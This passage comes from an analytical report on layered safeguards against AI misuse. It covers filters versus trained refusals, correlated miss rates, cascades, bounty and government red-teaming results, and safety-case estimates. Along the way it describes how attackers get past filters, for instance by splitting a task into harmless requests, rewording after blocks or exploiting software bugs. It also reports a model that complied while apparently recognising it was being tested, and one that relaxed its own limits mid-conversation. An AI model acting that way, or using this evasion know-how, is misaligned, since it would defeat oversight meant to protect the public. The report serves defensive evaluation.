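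Suspending accounts after a few blocks limits the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a user who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Suspending the account after five blocks reduces that chance to about 5%, but the user could restore it to 63% by opening twenty new accounts.

The same rule would also suspend honest people. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of messages and a customer sends 1,000 a month. The customer can expect one false flag a month, and if flags occur at random, the chance of five or more is about 0.4%. In a service with a million such customers, the rule would suspend about 3,700 of them every month. False flags also tend to fall on the same people. A virologist who sends 200 messages a month and has 5% of them flagged has about a 97% chance of getting five or more flags. Flag counts are therefore better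 for choosing which accounts a person should review than for deciding which to suspend.

When a filter blocks several answers on the same subject and then lets one through, reviewers should look at that one first. If the user was an attacker, it is probably a miss, and comparing it with the blocked attempts shows which change got past the filter. If the user was honest, the earlier blocks were probably false positives. Either way, the sequence provides labelled examples close to the threshold, where they are most useful for improving the filter.

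Companies already block or ban users. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development. According to the Chinese summary, OpenAI banned accounts after hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons. Such bans can come too late, as when one company suspended GAO's covert account only after testing had ended and the investigators already had their plan.

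### How much to tell the user

An operator can slow probing by showing users less about how the filter responds. The operator can use the same stock message for input and output blocks, leave scores and matched phrases out of it, hold text back until the filter has checked it, and add a small delay so that blocked and permitted requests take similar times. The added delay also affects users whose requests raise no suspicion.

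Vague block messages hurt honest users, who can't tell what to do next. "I can't help with that" could mean that the subject is forbidden, that one phrase caused a false alarm, or that the service has a fault. The user may keep rewording a request that the filter will block in any form, or abandon one that needed only a small change. This would affect many people, since even a filter with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can send about half of its block messages to people who asked for nothing harmful. Some of them will try again several times, which adds false alarms to the records the operator uses to find attackers.

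Vague messages also make independent testing harder, and a developer may spend days rewriting instructions to the model when the filter is the cause.

A reasonable compromise is to give the user the general subject of the block, a reference number and a way to report a mistake, give the developer the name of the safeguard, and let staff look up the full record. Developers can act on Anthropic's policy-area field, which identifies a block as being about biology, for example, but doesn't reveal how close the text came to passing. An operator can measure the drawbacks of a vaguer message by showing two versions to random groups of users and comparing how many in each group retry, complain or leave.

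## Comparing the filter with refusals trained into the model

The US government and Cisco tested finished products, so their results could not show whether the model or a filter had failed. To compare the two safeguards, a tester has to send the same requests with each one switched on and off.

### The same requests under four conditions

The full experiment needs four versions of a service: one with no safeguard, one with only the model's trained refusals, one with only the filter, and one with both. For the two versions without trained refusals, the developer has to supply a "helpful-only" model, which has had little or none of the usual training to refuse. The tester sends the same harmful and harmless requests to all four and counts, for each, the harmful answers that reach the user and the harmless requests that the service wrongly refuses or blocks. The numbers below are invented.

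| Version | Harmful answers to 1,000 harmful requests | Harmless requests blocked, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 900 | 0 |
| Trained refusals only | 200 | 10 |
| Filter only | 90 | 10 |
| Both | 60 | 18 |

The filter misses 90 of the 900 harmful answers that the helpful-only model writes, or 10%. It misses 60 of the 200 that the trained model writes, or 30%. This can happen because a disguised request that gets past the trained refusals often produces a disguised answer, which is also harder for the filter to catch. A miss rate measured on a helpful-only model's answers can therefore be much lower than the miss rate on the trained model's answers.

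Adding the filter to the trained model prevents 140 harmful answers, while adding trained refusals to the filter prevents only 30. Each addition blocks 8 more harmless requests. Someone who compared only the versions with neither safeguard and with both would see harmful answers fall from 900 to 60 and could credit either safeguard with most of the improvement.

The choice of jailbreaks can bias the comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test whose prompts came from automated attackers instructed to get past GPT models. OpenAI notes that its older models' low refusal rates were expected because the prompts were designed to defeat them. Similarly, jailbreaks developed against a model's trained refusals will make a filter look good, since nobody has tried to get past it. Red-teamers should have equal time to develop attacks against the trained refusals and the filter.

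If the filter includes an activation probe, tests of the filter-only version may understate what the probe contributes in normal use. The helpful-only model has different weights, so a probe fitted to the trained model may work less well on it.

### Which safeguard gets the credit

A tester who can't get a helpful-only model can still use the filter's logs to separate the filter's blocks from the model's refusals. Suppose that, in the last row of the table, the model refuses 700 of the 1,000 harmful requests, the filter blocks 140 answers, and another 100 answers are too poor to be harmful. The filter then accounts for 140 of the 840 refusals and blocks, or 17%, although a report might credit it with all of them.

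In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured the share of refusals produced by the filter, keeping the defence, models, requests and judge the same. It was 0% in one setting, 41–45% in another and 99% in a third, although all three would have had the same description in a results table. On one model, a filter that handles images and one that handles only text seemed about equally good, with 100 and 91 of 100 responses counted as refusals. The first filter produced 99 of the 100 refusals, but the second produced none of the 91, which all came from the model.

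The 99% setting was unrealistic because it gave the filter the plain text of requests that the attacker had encoded, which a filter in a real service would not have. To interpret a filter's test results, readers therefore need to know exactly what text the filter received and how many of the blocks it made itself.

Wrongful refusals of harmless requests also need to be separated into those caused by the filter and those caused by the model. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) compares several added defences on requests that look harmful but aren't. The choice of defence made little difference with Qwen3, which already refuses readily, and the paper attributes most of the refusals to the model's own training. An operator using such a model could replace the filter and still get nearly as many complaints about wrongful refusals.

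### Anthropic's 2025 comparison

An early comparison from Anthropic, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), covers two of the four conditions. The researchers tested a Claude model with and without two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers. They generated the classifiers' training examples from written rules about chemical weapons, and tested with synthetic jailbreaks held out of the training data. Without the classifiers, 86% of the jailbreaks got through, compared with fewer than 5% when the classifiers were added.

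The classifiers therefore stopped at least 94% of the attempts that would have got past the model. That figure covers both classifiers, so it doesn't measure the output filter alone. The attempts were also fixed in advance, so they couldn't be changed in response to a block.

Sharma and colleagues also invited 405 people to attack an earlier, stricter prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. After what the researchers estimate was more than 3,000 hours of work, nobody had got it to answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. One reported jailbreak appeared to succeed, but only because a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. A trained refusal cannot fail this way because it doesn't depend on other software to stop the text in time.

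The classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing use by 23.7%. Both figures are now out of date. The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used less than a fortieth of the computing power of Anthropic's first exchange classifier.

Trained refusals have improved too. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, which leaves far fewer answers for a filter to catch. These tests differ from Anthropic's, so comparing the 91.5% with the 14% doesn't show how much refusals have improved since 2025.

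### What the September 2026 system cards measured

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with the same weights. Fable is open to the public and has strict filters for biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these filters for vetted users.

The table separates results for the model alone from results for the guarded service.

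| Test | Safeguards in place | Result on harmful requests | Result on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, biology | Trained refusals | Safety score of 0.998 on severe requests and 0.970 on dual-use ones | 2.2% refused |
| GPT-6 Astra, biology, tested by SecureBio | Trained refusals and filters | 82.9% refused | 4.7% refused |
| Fable 5.1, 16 policy areas | Trained refusals | 94.67% of responses harmless | 0% refused |
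| Fable 5.1, same areas | Trained refusals and the chat app's instructions | 99.53% of responses harmless | 0.34% refused |
| Fable 5.1, 200 harmful and dual-use cybersecurity questions | Trained refusals and filters | Useful information for 2, both dual-use | Not tested |

The first two rows come from different tests, so the apparent drop in Astra's safety after OpenAI added filters doesn't measure the filters' effect. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, chose its own requests and decided which ones the service should refuse. It also counted refusals, while OpenAI counted safe responses, which can include a harmless partial answer.

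Each row can still be compared with the same test on an older model. In OpenAI's test of the model alone, the safety score on severe biology requests rose from 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.998 for Astra, while wrongful refusals doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. In SecureBio's test of the guarded service, the share of harmful requests refused rose from 66.2% to 82.9%, and wrongful refusals rose from 1% to 4.7%. Astra's safeguards are stricter by both measures, and some of the improvement came from refusing more requests overall, including those of honest users.

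The two rows for Fable's 16 policy areas come from the same test. The chat app adds a system prompt, written instructions that the model receives before the user's message. With these instructions, harmful responses fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, with no filter and no change to the weights. A comparison therefore has to use the same system prompt in all four versions, or readers may attribute the effect of the instructions to the filter.

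Fable and Mythos could provide an excellent comparison because they are the same model with different filters, but the card doesn't report results for the same harmful requests under both. It does show how much ability the filters withhold. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 built a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials using known flaws in the Firefox browser. Fable's classifiers fired on every kind of cybersecurity test that Anthropic tried, so the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and Fable's results were nearly identical to that model's.

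The trained model may have been right to help in the Firefox trials, since security staff do this work for legitimate reasons. The model has little means of checking who is asking, and Anthropic uses the filter to decide who can get such help. OpenAI also varies its safeguards by user. Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit under its ordinary safeguards, and 92% under Daybreak Blue, an access programme for defenders. OpenAI doesn't say how much of that difference came from the filters and how much from the model's refusals.

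### How the two differ in use

An operator can usually change a filter faster than a model. Trained refusals may also change unintentionally from one model to the next. In Anthropic's test across 16 policy areas, 97.09% of Mythos 5's responses were harmless, compared with 94.67% for its successor. A filter that reads only text could enforce the same policy on both models, while an activation probe would need retraining. However, a system prompt can change a model's behaviour in minutes without retraining, and OpenAI trained Astra with a stricter refusal setting that the company can turn on for accounts that seem risky.

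The model also has more context than many filters, since it processes the whole conversation and the developer's instructions. But that context can also weaken its refusals. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in a conversation. They also found it slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to speak as an extremist when the user framed the request as an academic or historical exercise. It is harder to argue past a filter that judges content by fixed rules, whatever purpose the user states.

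Neither safeguard helps much if it receives only harmless pieces of a task. Trajectory Labs, which tested Fable 5.1 for Anthropic, spent about 74 hours trying to get working exploits. In 10 sessions, its testers split the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows and kept the target and the goal from the model. Four sessions ended in a working exploit, but only after a second, less capable model had supplied the critical steps. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal.

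**Partial and safer answers.** A model can help with only the harmless part of a request. When Mythos 5.1 was asked for a scene in a novel about a deceptive phone call on polling locations, it wrote about the scene but left out the caller's script, which would have worked just as well outside the story. A filter that only blocks or passes text would have blocked the whole scene. The model can also misjudge where to stop. In another test, it declined to give an injection dose for an illegal drug but described how to make the injection safer in so much detail that Anthropic's strict grading counted the response as harmful.

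Instead of blocking a request outright, some filters pass it to another model, which may be less careful. When Anthropic audited Fable 5.1 with this fallback turned on, Fable behaved slightly worse overall than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. Adding a filter can therefore lead to more harmful answers of some kinds, contrary to the pattern in the invented table.

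A test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, shows a larger effect. With Anthropic's special protection against such attacks turned off, an automated attacker succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts against Fable 5.1 in coding tasks. All the successes came from the roughly 64% of requests that the cybersecurity filter had sent to Opus 4.8, and none from the 2,826 that Fable answered itself. The requests that triggered the filter may have already been more dangerous. On another set of fixed attacks, the success rate was about the same with and without the fallback to Opus 4.8, so the effect depends on the attack. Testers should include the fallback model whenever the real service uses one.

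**Transparency to users.** A model can explain what it won't do and why, while a filter often shows only a stock message. Either is better than a safeguard that users can't detect. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it planned to give worse answers, without saying so, to users who seemed to be working on advanced language models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that researchers objected strongly, partly because they could no longer trust their measurements of the model. Within days, Anthropic decided to switch those users openly to Opus 4.8 instead. A tester comparing the four versions would have had the same problem, since a deliberately weakened answer could look like a limit of the model's ability.

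A model may process Hindi better than its filter does and still refuse harmful requests less reliably in Hindi than in English. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's refusals in seven languages but reported only a combined rate of 5.33% harmful responses, which could be spread evenly across the languages or concentrated in one or two. Running the four versions separately in each language would show which ones need the filter to make up for weak refusals.

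### Fine-tuning and downloaded weights

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, often on a customer's own examples. It can weaken trained refusals because it changes the weights that hold them. Anthropic's experiments show how much the refusals depend on training. A helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 ran simulated campaigns to discourage voting and inflame social divisions, with median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, while the fully trained model refused both tasks.

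Anthropic made the helpful-only version deliberately, so this result doesn't show how many refusals a model would lose if a bank fine-tuned it on customer-service messages. The bank can find out by sending the same harmful requests to the model before and after fine-tuning, with the filter off.

A filter that reads text has its own weights, so fine-tuning the main model doesn't alter it. It may still miss more harmful output if the model starts writing in a specialised style the filter hasn't been trained on. An activation probe is more vulnerable because fine-tuning changes the activations it reads. An operator should therefore retest the probe after fine-tuning.

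A service's filter isn't part of the model's weights, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it. Any trained refusals remain, as people who ran DeepSeek's model without its app found. In the invented example, removing the filter would raise the number of harmful answers from 60 to 200. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune them to remove the refusals, which could raise the number to nearly 900.

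A developer can publish a guard model alongside the weights but can't make other people run it. Only the trained refusals are built into the downloaded model, and whoever has the weights can remove them by changing the weights. A safety result for a hosted service shouldn't be used to describe a downloaded copy of the same model.

### Can a weaker filter judge a stronger model?

Besides being quicker to update, separate filters are easier to test. A tester can save 10,000 answers, run two versions of a filter on them and find every verdict that changed. To test a change in trained refusals, the tester has to generate new answers from the model, and these vary from one run to the next. Retraining the model may also affect its other abilities, so the developer has to check much more than its refusals.

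The main argument against relying on a filter is that a small model may be unable to interpret what a larger one has written. The mathematical proofs about filters with less computing power rule out a guarantee that would hold for every possible model. In practice, though, a filter has a narrower job than the model it guards. It can recognise that an answer describes a forbidden experiment without being able to design one. Anthropic has used classifiers built from its smaller Haiku models to guard the larger Opus. A smaller filter works less well when the harm depends on a subtle technical detail, or when the model has disguised its answer.

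An activation probe avoids part of the problem by reading the larger model's own activations. When OpenAI's activation classifiers flag an answer that Astra is writing, the service pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether it is harmful. A probe fails if the signs of harm are missing from the activations or differ from those in its training examples.

Understanding a request also doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse it. Anthropic's researchers studied an early version of Mythos 5.1 with a tool that translates a model's activations into words. In some conversations, the activations suggested that the model had recognised it was being tested on whether it would refuse, and it complied anyway. The researchers chose conversations that their monitoring had already flagged, so these cases don't show how often this happens. But a more capable model wouldn't necessarily avoid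 this kind of failure, and even a weaker filter could catch it.

The better safeguard for a given kind of harm depends on why the harmful answers occur. If the model can detect the harm but a user can still persuade it to help, an outside filter is useful because the conversation has less influence on the filter's decision. If the harm is too subtle for the filter, better refusals or a probe will help more. Testers can tell these cases apart by having experts read the harmful answers the model gave, then checking which ones the filter caught.

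Using both safeguards helps most when they make different mistakes. OpenAI trained Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that their mistakes would overlap less. Separate training doesn't guarantee less overlap, because both may have learned from similar examples and the same written policy. The two safeguards probably still share weaknesses if the filter misses a much larger share of the trained model's harmful answers than of the helpful-only model's answers to the same requests.

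## Estimating how reliable the layers are together

Suppose a service has two safeguards, and each misses 5% of harmful answers. Multiplying the two rates gives the correct share that gets past both, 0.25%, only if the safeguards' mistakes are independent, meaning that a harmful answer the first has missed is no harder than any other for the second to catch.

### Why multiplying miss rates goes wrong

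Now suppose that 2% of harmful answers are in a form that neither safeguard can read, so both miss all of them. Each safeguard still misses 5% overall, which means it misses 3 out of every 98 of the other answers, or 3.06%. If the mistakes on those other answers are independent, then

joint miss rate = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306² = 0.021

About 2.1% of harmful answers get past both safeguards, more than eight times the rate predicted by multiplying their individual miss rates. Nearly all of these answers fall in the blind spot the two safeguards share, so adding more layers with the same blind spot barely helps.

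| Layers, each missing 5% | Joint miss rate if independent | With a 2% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.09% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 2.003% |

If the operator halved both safeguards' mistakes outside the blind spot, the two-layer rate would fall only from 2.09% to 2.02%. Closing half of the blind spot would lower it to about 1.1%.

Safeguards can share mistakes even if neither has a complete blind spot, because some harmful answers are harder for both to catch. Suppose each safeguard misses 1% of the easier half of harmful answers and 9% of the harder half. Each still misses 5% on average, but together they miss 0.41%, the average of 0.01² and 0.09².

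For two safeguards with miss rates m₁ and m₂, the general formula is

joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + φ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here φ is the correlation between the two safeguards' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both miss exactly the same answers. With two 5% miss rates, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the joint rate to 0.7%, almost three times the independent figure. The blind-spot example has a correlation of 0.39. Someone who knows only the separate miss rates can't rule out a joint rate of 5%, in which case the second safeguard would add nothing.

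A tester can measure the joint rate directly by running both safeguards on the same harmful answers, even when one blocks an answer, and counting the answers both miss. With 300 harmful answers, the tester should expect about one joint miss at most if the safeguards fail independently, but about six in the blind-spot example, so a fairly small test can expose a large overlap. Showing that the joint rate is below 0.25% takes about 1,200 harmful answers with no joint misses.

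In the invented comparison of trained refusals and a filter, the misses overlapped in the same way. Multiplying the two miss rates would have predicted 20 harmful answers with both safeguards in place, but 60 got through.

### Where shared mistakes come from

Two layers can fail on the same inputs because their training data is similar. If a developer generates the examples for two classifiers with the same software, both training sets will lack the same kinds of harm. Layers can also fail together because they share a base model. Two guard models built from a language model with poor Swahili will probably both do badly in Swahili.

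The wording of the policy can cause shared mistakes that are harder to find. If the written rules leave out a dangerous technique, and a developer uses them to train the model's refusals, the filter and the automatic judge, all three systems may treat the technique as harmless. The test would then record no misses for that technique, because the judge wouldn't mark answers about it as harmful.

Layers can also fail together because of the software around them. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that software bugs created effective jailbreaks during development and red-teaming. A bug that sent every filter an empty string instead of the answer would disable them all, no matter how differently the developer had trained them.

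### How much real safeguards overlap

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) allows a rough check. It reports the recall of OpenAI's monitoring system on difficult cases for prompts, for generated text and overall. The table converts these figures to miss rates, on the assumption that "overall" counts a case as caught if the system flags either the prompt or the generated text.

| | Prompt check missed | Generation check missed | Both, if independent | Both, as reported |
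|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 25.1% | 20.2% | 5.1% | 19.4% |

On this reading, about four times as many cases got past both checks as would be expected if their misses were independent. In cybersecurity, the generation check missed 77% of the cases that the prompt check had missed, and adding the prompt check lowered the miss rate by less than one percentage point. The correlation between the two checks' misses is about 0.39 for biology and 0.82 for cybersecurity.

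The card doesn't define "overall", so the calculation would be wrong if the three figures came from different sets of cases. Heavy overlap is plausible, though, because the two checks use the same monitoring system and the same definitions of harm. The test also included many borderline cases, where any two checks are likely to fail together.

Anthropic's researchers looked for safeguards that overlap less. They compared their activation probe with two external classifiers, one small and one extra-small, on the same red-teaming exchanges they had used to test the probe. For each pair, they measured how similarly the two scores ranked the exchanges from least to most suspicious. The probe and the small classifier agreed less than the two external classifiers did with each other, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data. The probe probably picks up something different because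 it reads activations instead of text.

The researchers then averaged the scores of each pair. Pairing the probe with the small classifier gave the lowest attack success rate, well below that of either alone. Pairing the two external classifiers helped only modestly, although that pair uses more computing power. Every pair refused the same share of ordinary conversations, so the better result did not come from blocking more of them.

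This is good evidence that the kind of safeguard matters as well as the number. It does not give a joint miss rate, because agreement in ranking covers the exchanges that both classifiers judged correctly as well as those they missed. The researchers also chose the weights for each average on the test data, which slightly favours the combinations. Equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the small classifier, so the bias for that pair is probably small.

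Averaging the two safeguards' scores also differs from letting either one block an answer. If the threshold is 0 and the scores are +2 and −4, the average is −1 and the answer passes, even though the first safeguard alone would have blocked it. The advantage of averaging is that the operator has only one false-positive rate to control. If either safeguard can block an answer and each wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones, together they may wrongly block up to 0.2%.

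### Why a cascade is not two layers of protection

In a simple cascade, the second filter reads only what the first considers suspicious. A harmful answer therefore gets through if either filter misses it, whereas two separate filters both have to miss it. If the first filter misses 5% of harmful answers and the second misses 5% of those it receives, the cascade's miss rate is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.75%

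That is almost twice the miss rate of one filter. Operators use cascades to save computing power and reduce false positives. They limit the extra misses by giving the first filter a very low threshold. The first filter's false alarms only send harmless text to the second filter, so they don't block anyone.

Anthropic's first cascade used two external classifiers. The first stage used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and escalated roughly 10% of traffic to it. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade averages 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and 77% of that comes from the first stage. Reducing the second stage's compute would have saved little, so Anthropic replaced the first stage with an activation probe, which uses almost no compute.

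This production version guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score exceeds a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

For example, if the probe gives +1 and the classifier −3, the final score is −0.8. If the classifier gives +3, the final score is +1.9. The classifier can therefore override a weak flag from the probe, but it cannot catch a harmful exchange that the probe passes, because it never receives that exchange.

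Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic throughout December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system marked 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. The first cascade had a lower refusal rate, 0.036%, but used about eight times as much computing power.

These figures measure operating cost and inconvenience to users. They don't measure how much harm is in the 94.5% of traffic that never reaches the classifier. An operator can check the first-stage probe by running the classifier on a random sample of that traffic. Harmful exchanges are rare and the sample may contain few of them, so the operator should also test the probe on known harmful exchanges and report its miss rate on those separately.

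### What red-teaming of the production system found

Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for jailbreaks that worked across its eight weapons-related questions. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning one that drew detailed answers to more than five questions, but no universal jailbreak, which would have to work on all eight.

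One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is about 5 per million, the lowest rate of the four systems in the paper, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 28 per million. If the production system had the same rate as the first cascade, red-teamers would find an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in that many attempts, and one or none about half the time. So the production system may be no more robust than the first cascade. The evidence that it uses less compute is much stronger.

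The first cascade's bounty programme had also ended without a universal jailbreak. But expert red-teamers working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, using substantial effort and automated tools, according to a footnote in the paper. The bounty result therefore depended on who took part and what tools they had, and the same could be true of the production system's result.

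A test can also miss a weakness because it uses the wrong attacks. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard attacks succeeded 0% of the time against a pipeline, while an attack designed for layered defences succeeded 71% of the time. In November 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a case study of how the choice of attacks can make tests of monitors misleading.

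### How long government experts need

UK AISI tests safeguards in cooperation with developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reports universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested. It also compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert took 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards by finding and applying a publicly known weakness. Getting past the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

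That progress did not extend to every kind of harm. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives jailbreak times of about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. UK AISI explains that developers may build an extra monitor for a single category, leaving the others with fewer layers. A claim about "the safeguards" therefore needs to specify the harm, because the number of layers may range from four for some requests to one for others.

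The institute's results for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 were less encouraging. According to OpenAI, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks, such as developing exploits, with little apparent loss of ability. Unlike ordinary attackers, the testers could read the policy's exact wording and the monitor's reasoning, and they saw the monitor's verdicts immediately. OpenAI worked to block the reported jailbreaks, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

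OpenAI had also run its own automated search for jailbreaks, using more than 700,000 GPU hours. With blocking turned off, the best universal jailbreak it found let the model solve 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the figure was 10.0%, and further changes reduced it to 0%, though only for this one attack.

Long tasks should favour the defender, because they can involve hundreds of exchanges and each one gives the filter another chance to catch the harm. If a filter had a 99.5% chance of missing each of 300 harmful steps, independently of the others, it would still stop the task about 78% of the time. But a jailbreak that works on the filter at one step may work at all of them, and UK AISI's success on long tasks suggests that this happens.

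The law firm Burges Salmon reports that UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the Constitutional Classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The tests uncovered universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic changed the system's design in response.

CAISI later tested the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, before and after Anthropic's June 2026 update. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but does not say how long the researchers spent or what they tried. A developer's summary of a government test is weaker evidence than a published account of the test's method and duration.

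### What time to break measures

Time to break measures how much work a given attacker, with a given level of access, needed to reach a given standard of success. UK AISI counts a jailbreak as successful if it extracts forbidden information that is about as accurate as a similarly capable model without safeguards would give. Anthropic's red-teamers had to get answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Because these standards differ, times from the two programmes can't be compared directly.

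The estimated time to find a vulnerability also depends on whose hours are counted. The person who found the production system's one vulnerability reported spending 30 hours on it, but all the red-teamers together spent 1,736 hours. The total is a better guide to how much effort a group needs on average because it includes the people who failed. With only one success, though, that average is very uncertain, with an interval from roughly 300 to 69,000 hours per vulnerability.

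A single search time is an imprecise estimate of the average. If an expert has the same chance of success in every hour, one search that took seven hours is consistent with a true average anywhere from about 2 to 276 hours. UK AISI's two search times probably reflect a real improvement, since the first system was broken through a known weakness, but the improvement could be much smaller or larger than the 40-fold difference UK AISI reports.

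A search that finds no jailbreak gives only a lower limit on the average time needed to find one. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* describes a public bounty for Fable 5 in which about 100,000 attempts, over an estimated 1,000 hours, produced two jailbreaks for specific tasks and no universal one. By the rule of three, the average time to find a universal jailbreak was probably more than about 330 hours for those participants. In another test, 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying and failing to create ransomware using Claude Opus 4.8 behind Fable's safeguards. By the same rule, this shows only that the average time to succeed is probably more than about seven hours.

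Some testers instead measure how much money an attack takes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker using FAR.AI's automated toolkit would spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain tested. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

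This makes it easier to compare models, because each faces the same toolkit. But UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for the same GPT-5.6 model family within hours. Both results can be true because UK AISI's experts could adapt to the monitor's verdicts and reasoning, while FAR.AI ran a fixed set of techniques and deliberately held some back. FAR.AI also notes that jailbreaking expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. The $14,000 is best understood as the cost of one kind of search, and a skilled person may find a jailbreak for less.

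The time and cost of finding a jailbreak don't measure how hard it is to use afterwards. A prompt that took an expert seven hours to write may take someone else ten seconds to copy. Time and cost also don't show whether a novice could have found the jailbreak, whether the model's answers were correct, or whether anyone could use them to cause harm. UK AISI gives similar warnings about its own figures.

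### Turning the evidence into a claim about risk

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. UK AISI published an example for misuse safeguards in May 2025. The simplified case below uses invented numbers to estimate how often people would use a model to cause one kind of serious harm.

| Step | Estimate | Possible evidence |
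|---|---|---|
| People who try each year | 200 | Investigations of past misuse |
| Time an amateur needs to get past the layers | 150 hours | An expert's 30 hours, multiplied by 5 |
| Share who keep trying that long | 5% | Mostly judgement |
| Share of those whom account monitoring fails to stop | 50% | Tests of the monitoring |
| Chance that a person who gets through causes serious harm | 1 in 1,000 | Studies of how much the model helps |

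Multiplying the number of people by the three shares gives 200 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.005 incidents a year, or one every 200 years. With no safeguards, the same assumptions give 0.2 a year, or one every five years. The developer can then compare the result with the level of risk it has said it will accept.

The 30 hours comes from red-teaming. For the final step, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners are drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. According to Anthropic, it covers how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak can defeat every layer and still add little to the risk. The one Amazon reported for Fable 5 would score low on added ability, because Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same software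 flaws.

The weakest step is converting hours of work into the share of attackers who give up. Developers can pay experts to attack a safeguard and time them, but they can't run the same experiment on people who want to build a weapon, and there are too few known cases to show how long such people persist. With the same safeguards, the estimate falls to one incident every 1,000 years if 1% persist instead of 5%, and rises to one every 50 years if 20% do.

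Multiplying an expert's time by five to estimate a novice's is also a guess. UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts, but gives no figure. GAO's investigators, posing as novices, needed under 12 hours to get an attack plan from each product. Those products may have had weaker safeguards for the scenarios GAO chose, but the result is a reason not to assume a large multiple.

The calculation also treats every attacker as starting without a known jailbreak. If someone posted a working jailbreak and the developer took a month to block it, about 17 of the year's 200 attackers would try during that month. If all of them got through, the expected number of incidents for the year would rise from 0.005 to about 0.021, with most of the risk coming from that one month.

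Multiplying the steps can repeat the mistake of treating layers as independent. People who are willing to work for 150 hours may also be better at avoiding account monitoring. If monitoring failed to stop 90% of them instead of 50%, the estimate would nearly double, even if 50% was correct for attackers in general. A careful safety case would use an estimate of the monitoring's miss rate for persistent attackers specifically.

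The comparison with no safeguards can also overstate how much one developer has prevented. A person who fails with a well-protected model can try another, and FAR.AI's results suggest that the other may be much easier to attack. The safeguards reduce the total risk most when no weakly protected model can give the same help.

UK AISI makes the more modest claim that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay the point at which dangerous help becomes cheap and widely available, giving governments and others time to prepare. It expects the cost of building a model with any given ability to keep falling, so weakly protected models will eventually catch up. A safety case for delay still has to show that attackers can't easily get past the safeguards, but it only has to hold until similar abilities are available elsewhere.

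## Repairing a gap once it is found

A tester who finds harmful answers getting past a filter still doesn't know why the filter failed or how far the problem extends. A careful repair takes six steps:

1. Reproduce the miss.
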